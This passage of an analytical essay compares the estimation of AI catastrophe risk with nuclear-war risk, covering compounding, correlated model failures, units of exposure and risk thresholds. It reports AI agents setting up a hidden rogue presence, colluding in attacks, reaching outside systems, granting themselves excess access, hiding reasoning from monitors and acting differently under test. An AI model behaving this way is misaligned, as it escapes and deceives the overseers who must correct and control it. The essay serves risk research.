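The result varies by a factor of 125,000, although the number of initiating events is the same in every row. Hellman's 2008 calculation had two steps that he estimated by judgement, which changed his result by a factor of 25. He could at least draw on evidence about those steps, such as the battlefield weapons in Cuba, the unsigned order to General Pliyev and the odds that Kennedy and Bundy gave. Nobody has been through a crisis in which AI systems nearly took control of a company or a government, so there is no comparable evidence about the later steps toward an AI catastrophe.

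Cotra writes that the July incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a takeover, compared with the cheating by single agents that researchers had documented six months earlier. This is a judgement of how close the incident came to a takeover, not how probable a takeover is, since the next step could be almost impossible or almost certain. She also thinks the leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden presence of this kind by about the end of February 2027, a claim that is easier to check.

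For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had already looked for signs of this first step in agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. In the words of its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment. The finding makes the step harder to dismiss, but it doesn't give us a probability that we can multiply.

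When the steps are this uncertain, the meaning of a single estimate is open to dispute. Suppose each of the three steps is equally likely to have a 1% or a 50% chance, independently of the others. The average product is about one in sixty, but nearly all of it comes from the one case in eight where every step has a 50% chance. In half of the cases, the product is one in 20,000 or less. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues from this kind of uncertainty that averages mislead. Multiplying a chain of judged probabilities, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. But if we face the danger once and cannot tell which case we are in, the average is the right probability to use, because we may be in one of the few dangerous cases.

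Another approach avoids the chain and looks for similar events in history, as Lundgren did with general wars. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) collects sets of events that an AI takeover might plausibly resemble and uses them to work out a starting probability. Freitas Groff calls the exercise rough and subjective. Lundgren had to make one such judgement, that a war between nuclear powers would resemble a general war before 1945. For AI, an analyst must decide whether a takeover resembles anything that has happened before.

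### Expert estimates and their missing periods

AI researchers often state their views as *p(doom)*, their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios points out that some people mean human extinction by this, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. We saw similar confusion over "nuclear war", but p(doom) also usually has no time period, so it can't be converted into a yearly rate.

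| Whose estimate | Event | Period | Figure | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | "Doom" | None | 99.99% | Cannot be calculated |
| Median of 738 AI experts | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | None | 5% | Cannot be calculated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | AI ends humanity | 30 years | 10% to 20% | 0.35% to 0.74% |
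| AI Futures Project, worked example | Loss of human control | 18 months of full-speed development | 75% | About 60% |

The annual rate from the survey of 738 experts that *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* cites depends on the period its respondents had in mind. A 5% chance is about 0.5% a year over ten years and about 0.05% a year over a century.

Hinton's estimate gives both an event and a period. *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, in The Business Times, describes it as an earlier view of his. Converted to an annual rate, the estimate is close to many of those for nuclear war. But the conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year. Hinton was talking about advanced AI, so most of the danger presumably comes after more capable systems arrive.

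The 75% figure also covers a set period, but that period is a phase of development that may not have begun, and governments might prevent development from moving that fast. The Lugar survey and the 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute asked many people about the risk of nuclear attack by a fixed date, which makes disagreement easier to measure. Their answers were also judgements, but the respondents could compare them with decades of crises and false alarms.

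### Attempts to adapt reactor methods

Several groups have tried to build a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed this work in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* after a workshop with 22 experts. They explain that classical PRA assumes analysts can identify in advance the ways a system may fail. This assumption fits general-purpose AI poorly because people use it in open-ended settings, nobody fully understands how it reaches its outputs, and its mistakes can look like correct answers.

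Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) claim that the method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* yields quantified estimates of absolute risk, even for dangers without precedent. Assessors systematically trace how a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools could each lead to harm, and reason backwards from each harm to the features that could cause it. They then assign bands of likelihood and severity and record the assumptions behind them. However, the numbers in the bands still come from the assessors. If a band runs from 0.1% to 1% a year, the risk compounded over fifty years ranges from about 5% to 39%.

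Jackson and colleagues also describe a method that a team led by Malcolm Murray published in 2025. It estimates how often an attack begins, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. Analysts first use historical data to estimate these figures for attacks without AI, then ask experts how much an AI model's test scores should change them. This produces a range for expected damage per year. A companion study applied the method to cyberattacks, where past attacks provide a baseline that catastrophes lack.

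The same review warns that most current models assume their inputs are independent, which analysts can rarely justify. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be related. This is the same problem as with the two diesel generators, but with far less data about what the parts have in common.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) tries to combine written scenarios with an insurer's model, in which disasters arrive at random at some average rate and each causes a random loss. Insurers normally estimate that rate from past claims, but there are none for AI catastrophes, so the rate must again come from judgement.

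Compounding calculations can draw on data in one narrower area, how often language models misbehave. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely individual queries are to make a model produce an unwanted behaviour, forecasts that chance for the worst queries in a much larger set, and adds up the risk over a deployment. If each query had a one-in-ten-million chance of producing the behaviour, ten million independent queries would have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. This is sound evidence about how often a model gives a bad answer, but most bad answers cause no catastrophe, and the steps from a bad answer to a catastrophe remain unmeasured.

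### Risk in words

Developers could supply a rate for each of their systems, but their reports mostly rate risk in words such as "low". *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to assess the frameworks that twelve companies have published for managing catastrophic risk. Jackson and colleagues find that the thresholds in such frameworks are largely qualitative or based on capabilities. A typical phrase is "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which leaves unclear how much help is too much.

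A risk rating such as "low" can be compounded only after someone assigns it a probability. If the risks are independent, twenty models carry a total risk of 2% when "low" means one chance in a thousand per model, and 18% when it means one in a hundred. A company could honestly rate every model "low" in either case.

The same difficulty affects public debate. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in late November 2026 that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this would take many years of slower development and probably international agreement. Without numbers, we can't tell how much they disagree about the danger and how much about what counts as "very small".

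### How strong the support is in each case

The absence of a catastrophe so far sets an upper limit on the annual rate of nuclear war, but it hardly limits the rate of AI catastrophe. If we count from the end of 2022, when ChatGPT brought AI chatbots to the public, four years have passed. Under the same 5% test used for nuclear war, four years without a catastrophe exclude only rates above about 53% a year. This limit applies to the systems of those years, not to more capable ones.

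| Input | Nuclear war | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Record without the event | 80 years, upper limit about 3.7% a year | 4 years, upper limit about 53% a year |
| Initiating events | Seven years of American alarm records, and detailed archives on Cuba | Many incidents, few of them with a clear denominator |
| Later steps | No launches, but testimony and documents from people who came close | No cases and no testimony |
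| Expert judgement | Several surveys with a stated event and period | Few estimates that state both |
| PRA | Numerical estimates with very wide ranges | Methods, with numbers mainly for cyberattacks |

Researchers can repeat the early steps toward an AI catastrophe by putting the same agents through the same test a thousand times and counting how often they overstep their instructions. Nobody can rerun October 1962 to see how often the submarine officers would have fired. Evidence about how often agents exceed their authority could therefore become much better than any evidence about how often leaders misjudge a crisis. The main obstacle is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, a weakness that war games share. Participants in the 2026 workshop raised this worry about evaluations in general.

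## Whether successive AI systems are independent trials

Suppose we could assign each new AI system a probability of catastrophe, despite the thin evidence. To calculate the risk from ten systems, we would also need to know how much the safety of one system should change our estimate for the next. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ uses the same p for every system, so it assumes that nine safe systems provide no evidence about the tenth.

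### What multiplying requires

Even if the systems are closely related, we can multiply their chances of passing safely, as long as each chance after the first is calculated *given that the earlier systems passed*. The same condition applies to Nye's point about years that affect one another.

A risk estimate for a new AI system may already be conditional on experience with earlier ones. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, for example, counts experience with earlier models as one piece of evidence. If ten successive systems each received a 2% estimate made this way, the cumulative probability would be 18%, and we should make no further adjustment for dependence between the systems.

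Other estimates are judgements about a whole class of systems, made before any of them has run. If we assign each of ten systems a 2% risk on that basis, each one that runs without causing a catastrophe is evidence about the rest, and our estimate for the next one should usually fall.

### Ten systems at 2% each

We can see how much this matters by starting with 2% for each of ten systems and changing only how they are related.

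Suppose each of ten successive AI systems has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the systems are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If instead either all of them would cause a catastrophe or none would, the chance is only 2%, and if the first system doesn't cause one, the others won't either.

An urn with 18 red balls and 882 white ones can model a case in between, where drawing a red ball stands for catastrophe. We draw a ball, put it back, and add 100 more of the same colour. The first draw has a 2% chance of being red. If it is white, the urn now holds 18 red balls out of 1,000, so the next draw has a 1.8% chance. After nine white draws, the chance is 18 in 1,800, or 1%. The chance of at least one red ball in ten draws is 13%.

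Statisticians call this the beta-binomial model. Its *correlation* measures how closely the systems' outcomes are related, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are always the same. Here it is 0.1, so learning that one system would cause a catastrophe would raise our estimate for any other from 2% to 11.8%. The urn gives the same results as ten systems that share one unknown risk level, like the uncertain yearly rate of nuclear war.

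| How the ten systems are related | Chance for the tenth, if nine have passed | Total for 10 systems | Total for 100 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Modest shared cause (correlation 0.1) | 1% | 13% | 37% |
| One shared fate | 0% | 2% | 2% |

If each of ten AI systems has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is between 2% and 20%, however the risks are related. Assuming independence gives about 18%, which is close to the worst case for that starting risk. The assumption about dependence matters more as the number of systems grows.

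### How often different models make the same mistake

There have been no AI catastrophes, so nobody can measure the correlation between them, but researchers have measured how often different language models give the same wrong answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of multiple-choice results. In one, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also had more errors in common,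 which suggests that the strongest systems may be the least independent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting errors. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

These comparisons depend on how often we would expect independent models to agree. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two models with nothing in common would still agree more often than random guessers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by estimating how tempting each wrong answer was from the answers of other models. Across 38 models and ten sets of test questions, pairs still agreed on wrong answers more than expected. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means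 complete agreement, the excess was 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.09 for the least alike.

Even this correction is debatable. If all the models share a blind spot, a baseline drawn from those models will make their shared errors look like the result of hard questions and understate the correlation. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any claim that models agree too much depends on the chosen baseline and on which models and questions are compared.

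A wrong forecast is a very different event from a catastrophe, and we have no reason to think that the two have the same correlation. We therefore can't justify putting the 0.77 into the urn model, which would bring the total for ten systems down to about 3%. The studies give us good reason not to assume independence, but they are only weak evidence about what to assume instead.

### Where AI systems differ from nuclear crises

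Copies of one model share every flaw, whereas no two nuclear crises have been identical, so counting each copy or each use as an independent trial can greatly overstate the risk. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and that each use of a flawed model has a one in 1,000 chance of triggering a catastrophe. The average chance per use is one in 50,000, which compounds to 9.5% over 5,000 uses. The actual risk is just under 2%, and more uses can't raise it above 2%, because a model without the flaw is safe every time.

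Successive models share data, methods and staff, which also makes their risks correlated and lowers the cumulative risk for a given starting risk. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless example. While training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, the company had unknowingly given high rewards for metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. The metaphors spread to answers given without that personality, and then to later models, partly because OpenAI reused model outputs as training data. Anthropic also trains new models on transcripts from older ones, and says that training on a model's outputs often passes on its tendencies.

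Filtering the data may not stop this. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) discusses *subliminal learning*, an effect that Cloud and colleagues discovered. A model trained on another's output can pick up its preferences, and even its misalignment, after researchers have removed every visible trace of the trait from the data. But according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the effect occurs mainly when the two models start from the same parameters. Subliminal learning could therefore link versions that a company builds from one base model, and should matter less for a model trained from scratch.

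Nuclear crises also shared causes, such as weapons, war plans and sometimes leaders. But Kennedy and Khrushchev were both out of power within a few years of the Cuban Missile Crisis, while the same team may release a new AI model within months of its last.

A crisis ends, but a released model can stay in use for years, which raises the cumulative risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and that users can bypass its safeguards. To "pass", such a model has to remain safe for as long as people keep copies. Suppose a company releases ten independent systems a year apart, each with a 2% risk in its first year and 0.2% in every later year. After ten years the cumulative risk is 25%, compared with 18% if each system posed a risk only in its first year.

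Nuclear crises are few and visible, while AI deployments overlap. After Cuba, the superpowers had time to set up a hotline before the next serious confrontation. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause of the goblin habit, so the new model had it too. Overlap doesn't change the total risk in the urn model, where nobody acts on what they see. In practice it raises the total, because a developer can use a near miss with the third of ten systems to fix the other seven only if it hasn't already released them.

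In deterrence, both sides fear the same outcome, and that fear gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to retreat. AI developers compete for gains, and a company that slows down may lose customers to one that doesn't. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use "safety tax" for what a developer gives up to make a system safe. They expect private laboratories to avoid methods with a high safety tax for fear of falling behind. Competition therefore tends to raise the risk from each system, and it also makes systems more alike by leading companies towards the same methods with a low safety tax. The contrast with deterrence is only partial, since nuclear rivals also sought advantage and an AI catastrophe would hurt its developer too.

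Finally, the safe deployment of a weaker system may be weak evidence that a stronger one is safe. In the urn model, each pass adds 100 white balls. If a pass by a weaker system adds only 20, the total for ten systems rises from 13% to 17%, close to the figure for independent trials. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it still counted earlier models' record as evidence that the new one had no dangerous hidden goals, but it gave that argument less weight than before because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model but rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" because of its greater abilities.

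A safe record would be even weaker evidence if a model behaved well only because it could not yet succeed at anything worse. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, because it thinks they could not have hidden such a strategy without some slips.

The same question arises in the debate about the "first critical try", the first time that people build an AI powerful enough to take control if it tried. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* distinguishes two claims: that we must get that system right, and that we can't learn enough from lower-stakes systems to do so. If only the first is true, earlier systems would be useful practice, and each safe one would lower the chance of disaster with the critical one. If the second is true, a long safe record should barely change the estimated risk from the critical system.

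### Where they are alike

Both kinds of catastrophe are rare or unprecedented, so nobody can estimate the dependence between trials from the record. Hellman had one major crisis to work with, and even after a hundred safe AI systems we could not tell whether each was safe independently or all were safe for a common reason. The correlation of 0.1 is therefore illustrative, like the 2%.

Nuclear officers and AI companies both make decisions under time pressure, though an officer such as Petrov had minutes and an AI company usually has weeks or months. This pressure is a shared cause of failure, because if it leads one team to cut its checks short, it is likely to do the same to the next team or to a rival company.

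Warnings may go unheeded. The United States flew more nuclear-armed bombers during the Cuban crisis, although one had strayed towards the Soviet Union two months earlier. A recent AI example involves the chain of thought, the reasoning that models write before they answer. Companies can read it for signs of bad intentions, but if they reward or penalise a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out anything incriminating. Anthropic found that a technical error had let its reward code see this reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview, and that the same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that Anthropic had already noticed a smaller error of this kind in Opus 4.6, and argues that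 it should have reworked its process then.

Institutions also learn. OpenAI made a similar mistake with some of its models, accidentally grading their chains of thought during reinforcement learning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI discovered the error by building a tool that scans past training runs for it, and the tool may prevent it from recurring. After problems in early internal use of Mythos Preview, such as the model giving itself more access than it should have, Anthropic added training tasks that penalise such behaviour.

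Learning from earlier AI systems that caused no catastrophe makes one less likely from later systems, as the Moscow–Washington hotline may have made war less likely in later crises. How much this lowers the total risk depends on whether the lessons apply to the flaw that would cause a catastrophe. Stopping a model from exceeding its permissions in familiar settings may do little to prevent a fault that appears only in more capable models.

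### When a common cause makes things worse

Common causes lower the total in the three cases above, which can seem wrong because one undetected flaw shared by every system could make them all fail at once. Critics of "algorithmic monoculture", the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a kind, often compare it to planting a single crop species, which risks losing the whole harvest to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against relying on a quick analogy with agriculture, though the paper is mainly about decisions such as hiring and lending.

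A common cause of failure lowers the risk when a single failure is enough for a catastrophe and raises it when it takes several. If any one of ten AI systems could cause a catastrophe, a common cause makes their failures overlap, so the chance that at least one fails is lower. Safeguards work the other way, because a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail, as with the two diesel generators at a reactor. Dung and Mai imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and 10% if they always happen together.

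This is a practical worry, because the safeguards for current AI systems seem to share many weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven methods for making AI safe against seven conditions that could defeat them. The methods that took the fewest extra resources to add to current training, including training on human ratings of a model's answers, were vulnerable to nearly all the same conditions. Their comparison is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. Kim and colleagues provide some measurements for one kind of safeguard, in which one model checks another. The checking model tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

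The table combines both effects. It assumes that each system has two safeguards, that each safeguard fails 14% of the time, and that a catastrophe happens whenever both fail.

| | Ten systems are independent | Ten systems share one fate |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fail independently (2% per system) | 18% | 2% |
| Safeguards fail together (14% per system) | 78% | 14% |

The total rises down the table because the common cause makes each system more dangerous, and it falls across the table because the systems' failures overlap. With Dung and Mai's ten safeguards, the total for ten systems is one in a billion if all failures are independent and 10% if a single flaw causes them all. The objection is therefore right about safeguards, and anyone estimating the risk from a single system should allow for it in that estimate.

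A common cause can also make a disaster larger. If each of ten systems has a 2% chance of failing, the expected number of failures is 0.2 whether or not they are independent. But the chance that at least two fail is 1.6% if they are independent and 4.4% at a correlation of 0.1. The difference matters if people could survive one system's failure with the help of others that still worked. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a related distinction between a common cause, which strikes several systems directly, and propagation, in which damage spreads from one system to the next. Both can produce severe losses at the same time. The probability of a catastrophe that requires several systems to fail needs to be calculated separately from the probability of one that any single system could cause.

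For catastrophes that a single system could cause, the objection rests on a confusion between the size of the risk and the way it accumulates. Risk analysts use copulas to separate the probability of each risk factor from the dependence between factors, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains. Dependence lowers the accumulated total for a given risk per system, but it doesn't determine how high that risk is. If there is a 40% chance that every system has the same fatal flaw, the total is 40% whether we build one system or ten. That is more than twice the 18% from ten independent systems at 2% each. The total is higher only because the risk per system is 40% instead of 2%, and we would have to estimate that 40% from evidence about the flaw.

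## Choosing the unit of exposure for AI risk

The examples with ten AI systems counted each system as one exposure. We could count years, training runs or hours of use instead, and the compounding formula would work with any of them. But the chance of catastrophe per exposure and the number of exposures both depend on the unit, so a 2% risk means little unless we know whether it is per system, per year or per company.

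### Flight-hours, reactor-years and crises

Aviation regulators measure risk per flight-hour. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American regulator's guidance for aircraft makers, a fault that would normally destroy an aircraft should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight-hour or less. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this figure to a time when faults in aircraft systems caused about four accidents in every ten million hours, and engineers aimed for less than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible faults that could cause a fatal accident, so each could cause at most one accident per billion hours. The Federation prefers hours to flights because "it is time of exposure to risk that relates best to our lives".

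Some dangers arise once per flight, regardless of its length. Regulators still express them per hour by dividing the average probability per flight by the average flight length, as MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* explains. MathPages compares two systems that each have a one in 100 million chance of failing catastrophically on a ten-hour flight, so both just meet the hourly limit. One system's risk grows with time in the air, while the other's is the same on every flight, as might be true of a part that can fail only on landing. On two-hour flights, the system with the landing risk exceeds the limit by a factor of five, because the aircraft lands five times as often in the same number of hours. The USAF Center of Excellence for Airworthiness lets analysts measure risk per flying hour or per flight.

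Nuclear engineers count reactor-years because a reactor runs for months at a time, and many threats to it, such as grid failures and cracked pipes, become more likely the longer it runs. The unit also suits people who live near one plant. UK regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million, according to Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A government must also consider how many plants it has.

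Writers on nuclear war measure exposure in both years and crises. Years suit false alarms and technical faults, which can happen at any time, while crises suit escalation. To turn a per-crisis risk into a yearly one, we multiply it by the number of crises per year, as Hellman did.

Suppose one analyst thinks major crises are rare and dangerous, with one every fifty years and a 25% chance of war in each. Another thinks they are common and mild, with one every two years and a 1% chance of war in each. Both get a yearly risk of 0.5%. But if three crises happen in the next decade, the chance of war is 58% on the first view and 3% on the second. So readers can compare a yearly figure with a per-crisis figure only if the analyst also says how many crises to expect.

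### Six ways to count AI exposures

| Exposure unit | Mechanism of harm it fits | What we can count | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | Dangers that last as long as people use AI, such as misuse by criminals | Years | Growth in the number and ability of systems |
| Model generation | A flaw that every copy of a model shares | Major new models | How much people use each one |
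| Training run | A model that acts against its developer before release | Runs above a set size | Harm from later use |
| Public release | Misuse or failure outside the company | Announced releases | Training, testing and internal use |
| Agent-hour or task | Occasional errors by single agents | Company logs | Shared flaws and cooperation between agents |
| Developer | Weak security or rushed checks at a company | Companies | The size and pace of each company's work |

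Experts often estimate AI risk over calendar time. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, whose average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome between late 2025 and late 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year if the risk is constant, but AI systems may change so much in that time that most of the risk falls in the later years. The survey counted damage of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, a much lower bar than human extinction or a full-scale nuclear war.

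Public releases are easy to count because companies announce them, but counting only them would miss much of what went wrong in 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached outside systems during internal hacking tests. According to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), another OpenAI agent accessed a public chatbot while working on a training task.

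Koessler and colleagues think the risks could come largely from a few big decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. On this view, we should count training runs as well as releases. One possible cutoff for large runs comes from the EU's AI Act, which classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as posing systemic risk. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and a run in which agents can use the internet may be much riskier than a larger one without internet access.

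Measuring exposure by model generation suits risks from flaws that arise in training, but a generation has no clear start because developers keep changing models after their main training. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, also warns that several models together, or one model inside a larger system, might set off a catastrophe. Estimating risk separately for each model could leave out that danger.

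If the unit of exposure is a developer, it also needs a time period, because a company keeps taking risks for as long as it develops AI. The AI Futures Project's suggested limit of 1% a month therefore applies to one company for one month, and the industry's total risk depends on how many companies are taking that much risk.

### One catastrophe per billion agent-hours

Suppose AI agents cause one catastrophe per billion agent-hours on average. We invented this rate for illustration, though it equals the aviation limit for a single catastrophic fault. A fleet of 30,000 agents is plausible, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands in its July tests alone. If 30,000 agents run all year, they work 30,000 × 8,760 hours, or about 263 million agent-hours. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.263, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.263), or about 23%. With 300,000 agents, the expected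 number is 2.63 and the chance is about 93%.

A rate this low can be acceptable for aircraft because a crash mostly kills people on board, so a passenger is in no more danger when other airlines add flights. An AI catastrophe could harm everyone, so every agent-hour adds to everyone's risk. Keeping the yearly risk from 300,000 agents below 1% would require a rate below about one catastrophe per 260 billion agent-hours.

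These figures treat the agent-hours as independent, but copies of one model share its flaws. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has a dangerous flaw. If it does, its agents cause one catastrophe per 50 million agent-hours, and otherwise they cause none. The average risk in the first hour is still one in a billion, but the total risk can't exceed 5%. The table also includes a case with a 50% chance of a flaw that causes one catastrophe per 500 million agent-hours, which gives the same first-hour average.

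| | 30,000 agents for a year | 300,000 agents for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agent-hours | 23% | 93% |
| 50% chance of a shared flaw | 20% | 50% |
| 5% chance of a shared flaw | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, 30,000 agents are almost certain to trigger the flaw within a year if it exists, so adding more makes almost no difference. An analyst who knew only the average rate could not tell which row applied.

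The FAA uses more than a rate to deal with such faults. Under its guidance, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and analysts should also consider whether one cause could produce several failures. A flaw in every copy of a model looks like the kind of single failure the first rule is meant to exclude.

Agent-hours can also understate the danger. Some of the agents in the July tests found a way to communicate and attacked together. If harm requires agents to cooperate, the number of possible partnerships may matter more than the number of hours. Ten times as many agents can form about a hundred times as many pairs.

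The meaning of an agent-hour also changes as agents get faster. Suppose an agent's main risk arises once per task, when it receives a password. A new model that finishes a ten-hour task in one hour has the same risk per task as before but ten times the risk per hour. Counting tasks avoids this problem, which is similar to the one with the aircraft making shorter flights.

### Thresholds proposed for AI

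Koessler and colleagues define risk thresholds as limits on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. For example, a threshold might require that the chance of criminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage rise by no more than a set number of percentage points. This limit applies to one system and does not specify a time period.

They also imagine a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone will use its system to acquire a biological weapon. If 500 releases each added an independent risk of that size, the total would be about 4.9%. A limit on the risk from each release therefore limits the total only if someone also limits the number of releases. Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates are still too unreliable to settle decisions. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set *capability thresholds*, the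 levels of ability at which a model needs more safeguards.

Thresholds also need a scale of harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests bands, such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. The FAA already does this. It allows faults that significantly reduce safety margins to be up to about 10,000 times as likely as faults that would destroy the aircraft.

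Russell has also proposed a limit for extinction risk. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), a press interview reposted online, he starts from an acceptable meltdown risk of one in ten million per year. He concludes that an acceptable extinction risk would be one in 100 million to one in a billion, so AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". These multiples imply a present risk of 0.1%. But the article also quotes company leaders' estimates of 10% to 25%, which are at least ten million times his limit. The 0.1% and the leaders' estimates could differ because they cover different periods. Russell's limit seems to be per year, while the leaders gave no period, and a 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.1% a year.

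Likelihood scales can mix units too. A table in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* defines its bands by the chance of success per attempt, but illustrates them with the chance of being struck by lightning in a given year and the chance of winning a lottery with one ticket. Mixing up the units could greatly change an assessor's result, because a one-in-ten-million chance per attempt becomes a yearly risk of 9.5% if there are a million independent attempts a year. That is almost a million times higher than a one-in-ten-million chance per year.

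*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one company's framework 0% on expressing its risk tolerance in probabilities, because the framework referred only to a "heightened risk of severe harm".

Many companies instead measure *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the baseline may be the company's own previous model or a competitor's, so the total risk can rise without anyone noticing. If each new model is 10% riskier than the one before, each increase looks small, but the tenth successor is about 2.6 times as risky as the original.

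### Safety reviews and reporting cycles

OpenAI used several units of exposure in 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, built around Californian and EU rules, covers models that the company has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an earlier check, at the training run. A company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally a *safety case*, which is a structured argument from evidence about a system's risk. OpenAI calls this a goal to work towards and acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

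According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the argument, and each could veto the run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time. These rules could reduce the risk from each run, but they don't set a limit on the remaining risk. According to *Safety Cases*, an ideal safety case would put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system, and we could compound that figure.

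By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages for each model (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Counting each stage as an exposure includes research and internal deployment, which a count of releases misses, but it gives each model several exposures. If each stage had an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 0.3% for a model that went through all three and about 3% for ten such models.

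OpenAI's leaders have since proposed another unit, the crossing of a set capability threshold. InfoCom reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross one. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that these scores are hard to compare across laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Two companies could therefore make the same progress but count different numbers of crossings.

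AI risk reports are usually organized by calendar time. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to reconsider the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise them if further training or new integrations increase the risk. OpenAI also assesses the framework at least once a year. METR's frontier risk report covered one month of companies' internal AI use.

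A reporting period sets when the risk will next be reviewed, but the risk figure may cover a different period. A "low" rating in a six-monthly report could refer to the next six months or to the model's whole time in use. If "low" means 0.5% and the model is in use for three years, the total risk is about 3% if the rating applies to each six-month period, but 0.5% if it covers all three years.

### Tests for a good unit

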